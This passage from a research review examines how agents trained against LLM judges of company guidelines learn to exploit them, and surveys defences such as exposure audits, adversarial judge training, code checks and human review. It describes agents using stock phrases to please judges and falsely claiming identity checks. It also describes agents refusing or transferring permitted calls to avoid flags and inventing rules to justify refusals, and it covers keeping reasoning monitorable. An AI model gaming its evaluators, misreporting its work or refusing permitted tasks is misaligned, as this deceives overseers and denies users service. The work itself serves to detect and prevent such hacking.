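An agent can come to satisfy its judge instead of the guideline even without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that review contracts and legal compliance, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt and keeps the versions that score well. One judge checked whether the reviewing agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, but gave too much weight to certain legal terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a block of these terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding actual defects.

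In another case, a data-processing error labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. A judge trained on mislabelled synthetic violations could do similar harm by discouraging agents from doing something the company allows.

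Wahi is the sole author of this field report, and most of the test suites have fewer than 20 cases. The two pass rates must also come from different numbers of explanations, because none of the suites is the right size to produce both. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but the way it came about matches Wang and colleagues' controlled results for planted words.

### What carries over to guideline judges

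None of these four studies trained an agent with a judge that checked a company's rulebook, so we can only infer how their results apply to guideline judges. A guideline judge has one advantage over the chat judges in Liu and colleagues' study, which had no list of real rules to check the agent's invented one against. It has the rulebook in its prompt, and CompliBench requires it to name the guideline that governs each turn, so a program could reject any verdict that named a guideline not in the rulebook.

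However, the judge must still decide which of the real rules applies, and most of GPT-5's errors in CompliBench occurred at this step. The agent's words can influence that decision. If the agent says it is "starting the claims workflow", the judge may match the turn to a workflow that permits a claims intake and overlook the rule that requires a transfer. An agent could therefore get the same reward by making a lenient rule look relevant as by inventing one.

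The agent also partly controls which facts the judge sees. The wheelchair rule applies only if the caller reports damage and asks about compensation. An agent might learn to avoid asking what the caller wants, or to summarize the call as a general enquiry about baggage. The judge would then find no trigger in the transcript and no violation. Nobody appears to have tested for this. Tool-call records and the caller's own messages are harder for the agent to distort, so verdicts based on them should be harder to exploit.

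The length of training also matters, but the studies don't suggest a safe number of steps. Hacking began after 68 steps with the easiest planted bias, and real quality peaked at about step 200 with the weak rubric judge. The refusals rose sharply after 700 steps or more. Stoianov and colleagues trained their support agent for only 40 steps, so human assessors' continued preference for it is weak evidence of what longer training would have done.

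### Forms to expect in service calls

The strongest evidence is for agents using stock phrases to satisfy the judge. Agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments adopted such phrases to earn planted rewards, and Wahi's optimiser adopted them without any planted bias. In a service call, this is most likely to happen with rules about tone. An agent could open every reply with the same apology because the judge counts it as empathy, even when the caller has only asked for a phone number.

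There is also direct evidence that agents learn to claim they complied, from the self-praise runs and the refusals that praised themselves. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists such claims as a form of hacking, though it presents the list as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. A service agent might say "I have verified your identity" without having done so. The log would show a missing tool call if the check required one, but if the check consists only of questions, the judge has to look for them earlier in the conversation, and judges often miss violations that depend on earlier turns.

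Partly completed procedures are also likely, since they match the most common group of mistakes in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. If a rule requires the agent to confirm the date, the price and the passenger's name, the agent may learn the shortest version that the judge accepts. This would be hard to notice because the agent would appear to follow the procedure on every call.

An agent can also satisfy the judge through avoidance, which doesn't require the judge to make a mistake. The agent in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* stopped creating calendar events, including permitted ones, and the program that checked it correctly found no violation. Shan and Shao similarly describe models that score well on safety by refusing valid requests. The agent in Liu and colleagues' study combined avoidance with deception by refusing to act and then persuading the judge that a rule had required the refusal.

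None of these studies measured needless transfers, so it is only a conjecture that agents would learn to make them. But a reward that subtracts one point for each violation the judge flags favours short calls, and false flags make this true even for agents that break no rules. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of compliant turns, an agent that handles a call correctly over 17 turns averages −0.85, while one that transfers the caller after two turns averages −0.10. This incentive disappears if the reward is the share of turns judged compliant, because both agents then average 0.95.

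## What makes the judge harder to exploit?

Reasoning judges and penalties for drifting from the starting model did not reliably stop agents from exploiting their judges. Other remedies involve finding the judge's flaws before training, removing some of them, or making the reward depend less on the judge. Most of the experiments use maths or image questions, so applying their results to guideline judges takes some inference.

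### Auditing the judge and the agent before training

A judge can have a serious flaw that never matters, because training only reinforces what the agent actually produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this fact to predict which flaw an agent would exploit first. For each kind of invalid answer $f$, they calculated its exposure, the number of such answers that the judge would reward per training step:

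$$E_f = N \times p_f \times a_f.$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $p_f$ is the share of the untrained agent's answers that fit this pattern, and $a_f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1.

Lyu and colleagues tested the rule on 14 kinds of invalid answer, such as bare punctuation or a claim to be correct with no working. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The original model gave these invalid answers in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%.

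In 12 of the 36 main runs, the agent came to exploit a flaw in the judge, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone was enough to identify that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and the agent's starting habits alone were enough in 2.

The rule also worked on three judges that Lyu and colleagues had held out. With the first four judges, agents never exploited a pattern whose exposure was below 1.92. That threshold correctly predicted whether the agent would exploit a flaw in 8 of 9 runs with the held-out judges. In the ninth run, exposure reached 2.74 but the agent exploited nothing. In all five held-out runs where the agent did exploit a flaw, exposure correctly identified which one it exploited first.

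A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether agents would exploit it. One fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but agents exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. Fine-tuning had raised the judge's acceptance of one near-empty reply from 13% to 63%. A company that fine-tunes a guideline judge should therefore check the new version for new flaws, even if it is more accurate.

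Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. When few answers in a group earn a reward, GRPO gives each of them a larger advantage. A pattern also has to pass more often than the agent's average answer. In one run, the judge accepted 30% of answers with the pattern that Lyu and colleagues expected to win, but it accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern gained almost no advantage and a different one won.

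A similar audit of a guideline judge might produce these invented figures, again with 256 rollouts per step:

| Violation | Share of the untrained agent's rollouts | Share the judge passes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the wheelchair claim instead of transferring | 5% | 90% | 11.5 |
| Skips a required confirmation | 20% | 10% | 5.1 |
| Claims to have made an identity check it skipped | 0.2% | 95% | 0.5 |

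The agent would probably exploit the self-filed claim first, although skipped confirmations are more common and the judge is most lenient about false claims of identity checks. If the judge passes 60% of all rollouts, training will discourage skipped confirmations despite their exposure of 5.1, because they receive less reward than the average rollout.

A company could measure the judge's pass rates on synthetic violations, which a pipeline like CompliBench's can produce in large numbers. It is harder to measure how often the agent commits each violation. The company would need about 1,500 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs in 0.2% of them, and it can't rely on the judge to find violations it tends to miss. Code could narrow the search, for example by listing every wheelchair call without a transfer.

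The audit covers only patterns someone has thought to list. It would probably have missed the refusals with invented rules in Liu and colleagues' study, which ordinary models rarely write. It also predicts only the first exploit. In three runs with just two planted patterns, the second pattern later replaced the first. The threshold of 1.92 comes from one small model on maths problems, so it may not hold elsewhere.

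Fixing a single flaw in the judge may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the agent had exploited first. The agent exploited a different pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the agent exploited the same flaw as before.

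### Training the judge on what fools it

A judge can also learn to reject a whole class of invalid replies. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a class, discovered when a training run collapsed. The agent's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and announced a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct even though it had the right answer to compare them with.

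Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty replies on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. Some newer judges accept such replies much less often. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B never accepted 12 of their 14 test replies and accepted the other two on no more than 1.5% of problems.

To build a more resistant judge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test replies appeared among the new examples.

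The untuned 7B model accepted 12.6% of the near-empty replies. Fine-tuning on the ordinary examples alone reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the extra examples reduced it to 0.1%. Most of the average improvement came from the ordinary examples, but the extra ones also lowered the highest acceptance rate for any combination of reply and question set from 11.5% to 2.9%. They hardly changed the judge's agreement with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 instead of 0.91. Asking the untuned model to reason and vote over five verdicts raised its acceptance rate to 40.4%.

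*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) later found that the retrained judge wrongly accepted an average of 1.00% of one unfamiliar set of attacks, and up to 6.67% of another on a single group of questions. Its resistance therefore carries over to new attacks of a similar kind, though not completely. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments tested the judge on fixed replies, so they don't show what exploits an agent would find over hundreds of steps of training against it.

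For a guideline judge, the closest equivalent would be a dialogue in which the agent announces a step and then doesn't take it. A company could keep the line "I'll verify your identity now," delete the questions that should follow, and label the result a violation. It would also need dialogues in which the same line is followed by a proper check, or the judge might learn to flag the phrase itself. AgentPolicyForge uses a related method, adding the violations its guard missed to the next round of training data.

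### Showing the judge less and checking more with code

Extra information can lead a judge to give credit the agent hasn't earned. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and scored each answer against several criteria. When a criterion has a definite correct value, such as a time, a language model extracts the value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge assesses the other criteria.

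Neither the extractor nor the judge sees the image. A model that can see it may work out the answer itself and then credit the agent with a conclusion the agent never stated.

Yu and colleagues tested these safeguards on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately flawed ones. The last three columns show how often flawed answers wrongly received credit:

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the scorer |
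|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No code check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed, so a normal test set would not have revealed the difference. The improvements are modest, and they are measured imprecisely because there were only 250 flawed answers of each kind. Even with every safeguard, the judge gave credit to 18% of the answers written to fool it.

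Agents trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than agents rewarded only for correct final answers. The full method also used more detailed criteria, so this doesn't show how much of the gain came from the safeguards.

Hiding information from the judge gives less protection when the judge needs that information to grade the reply. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt and left only the reply and the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one set of maths problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

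A guideline judge has to read the conversation, but a company could give part of its task to a program. For the wheelchair rule, the judge could read only the caller's messages and decide whether the caller reported damage and asked about compensation. The program would then check whether a transfer took place. The agent could no longer pass by announcing a claims workflow or summarising the call as a baggage enquiry. However, the judge would sometimes need the agent's words too, because a caller's "yes, that's right" is unclear without the agent's question. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

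Code can also enforce a single rule alongside a broader reward. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) trained an agent for the retail tasks of τ²-bench with a reward of 1 for completing the task. A program subtracts 0.5 if the agent changes a customer's records without the required authentication, and the agent can't avoid this penalty by writing something persuasive.

The penalty still leaves an incentive to break the rule, because completing the task without authentication earns 0.5, while following the rule but failing the task earns 0. The researchers did not train a version without the check, so the check's effect on compliance is unknown.

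### Whether the judge should read private reasoning

Many agents write out private reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may reveal that an agent skipped a step on purpose. But if the reward depends on the reasoning, the agent can learn to keep skipping steps without writing down that it plans to. OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its graders, the models that score rollouts, do not read the reasoning.

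This rule can be broken by accident, as happened when graders in some of OpenAI's training runs scored the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with that analysis.

A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its findings don't affect the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. If the monitor finds that an agent is exploiting the judge, the company should fix the judge instead of penalising the reasoning that revealed the problem.

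Operational guidelines govern what the agent says and does, so a judge can assess compliance almost as well without the agent's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also removes one place where the agent could try to persuade the judge.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

When a judge is unsure, it could leave the decision to a person. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed such a system in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*. Their 4-billion-parameter judge estimates the probability that an agent completed its task. The system rejects dialogues below one threshold and accepts those above another, and people review the rest. Each threshold must keep the error rate among automatic decisions under a chosen limit, such as 10%, with 95% confidence.

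Several attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated dialogues. On one set of web tasks, a standard method that treated attempts as independent approved a threshold that would automate 98% of decisions. The error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of checks, instead of the 5% the method was supposed to guarantee.

Gan and colleagues repeatedly sample whole tasks at random and recalculate the error rate. They approve a threshold only if nearly all of these rates stay under the limit.

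With a 10% limit, the small judge could automatically reject 29.7% of customer-service dialogues from τ²-bench, and only about 1% of its rejections on new tasks were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't reject any of these dialogues under the same guarantee, but on web tasks it could reject 70.4%, compared with 58.5% for the small judge.

The guarantee offers limited protection against reward hacking, because the agent exploits violations that the judge passes, and the guarantee rarely covered automatic acceptances. It mostly limits how many good dialogues the judge rejects, which for a guideline judge means fewer false reports of violations.

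The guarantee also might not hold once the agent is trained against the judge. Gan and colleagues tested it on new tasks, but not on an agent trained this way. It could fail even if the agent doesn't exploit the judge, because violations become rarer as the agent improves, so a larger share of the judge's flags are wrong. The company would have to set the thresholds again with labelled dialogues from the current agent.

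Human review is also too slow to provide most rewards. Reviewing 70% of the 81,920 rollouts in Stoianov and colleagues' training run would have taken about 5,700 hours, at the six minutes each that Gan and colleagues assume. Selective review is more practical for a sample of dialogues taken at intervals during training.

### Refreshing the judge during training

Developers could also retrain the judge on labelled samples from the current agent. GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so the new version can be stricter overall without distorting the comparison, as long as the same judge scores every rollout in the group.

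No published study appears to have refreshed a guideline judge in this way while an agent trained against it. SENTINEL refreshes the tasks instead. At regular intervals, a language model identifies patterns in the agent's failures and writes up to 10 new tasks that target them. The agent's success rate rose from 66.4% to 74.9% with this method and was 69.0% after training on a fixed set of general tasks.

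As the agent improved, its failures shifted from missing tool calls to subtler breaches, such as acting without the customer's confirmation. A judge trained only on early failures might therefore get few examples of these breaches.

Gan and colleagues provide the closest evidence on retraining the judge. They had their judge label the dialogues it was confident were failures, then retrained it on those labels. On τ²-bench, the share it could reject automatically rose from 29.3% to 34.3% after one round and to 34.7% after two. On web tasks, however, a second round reduced the share from 58.5% to 46.5%, although only 2.4% of the new labels were wrong. Gan and colleagues attribute the drop to the one-sided selection of examples.

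This kind of self-training can't correct a flaw that the agent exploits. If the judge confidently passes self-filed wheelchair claims, those claims will never appear among its labelled failures. To catch such errors, people or a different judge must label some of the dialogues that the training judge passes.

The company should also check that the refreshed judge resists tricks it hasn't seen. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a suitable test for automatic checkers, in which new agents attack the finished checker. Some get only the task and the goal of the attack, some also get a list of known exploits, and others get the checker's source code. For a guideline judge, the equivalent of the source code would be its prompt and the rulebook.

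### A test protocol

A company could test a judge by training the same agent with and without the judge's verdicts in the reward. It should repeat both versions several times, because one run without exploitation is weak evidence that a judge is safe. Lyu and colleagues' agents exploited one judge in only one of three runs.

A reference judge from another model family should score both agents without affecting their rewards. CompliBench's judge is a Qwen model that learned from GPT-5's reasoning, so its reference judge should come from neither Alibaba, which develops Qwen, nor OpenAI. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) supports using different models. It tested two reward models that score reasoning steps, one from Qwen and one from Skywork. The Qwen model failed to penalise reasoning that didn't match the question but caught some invented reasoning, while the Skywork model did the opposite.

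A judge from another model family may still have the same flaws. Zhao and colleagues' near-empty replies fooled models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, although at very different rates.

Human reviewers should therefore label dialogues from the trained agent at several points in training, without knowing the judge's verdict or how long the agent had trained. The sample should include randomly chosen dialogues that the training judge passed. If reviewers find no violations in 300 of these, the true violation rate among passed dialogues is below 1% with 95% confidence.

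Old test dialogues can't replace this step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests missed new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks. Staff noticed these failures during limited internal use and built new tests from them.

The test calls should also include cases where the agent is allowed to act, such as a report of a delayed suitcase. The company would count needless transfers, refusals and completed tasks separately for each workflow, because an overall average hid the missing calendar events in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*.

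Compared with the agent trained without the judge's verdicts, the results might fall into one of these patterns:

| Violations found by the training judge | Violations found by people | Needless transfers and refusals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Fewer | No increase | The agent follows the guidelines better |
| Fewer | No fewer | Any result | The agent exploits the judge |
| Fewer | Fewer | More | The agent avoids violations partly by doing less |

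The third pattern would look like a success to anyone who counted only violations, even with perfectly accurate labels.
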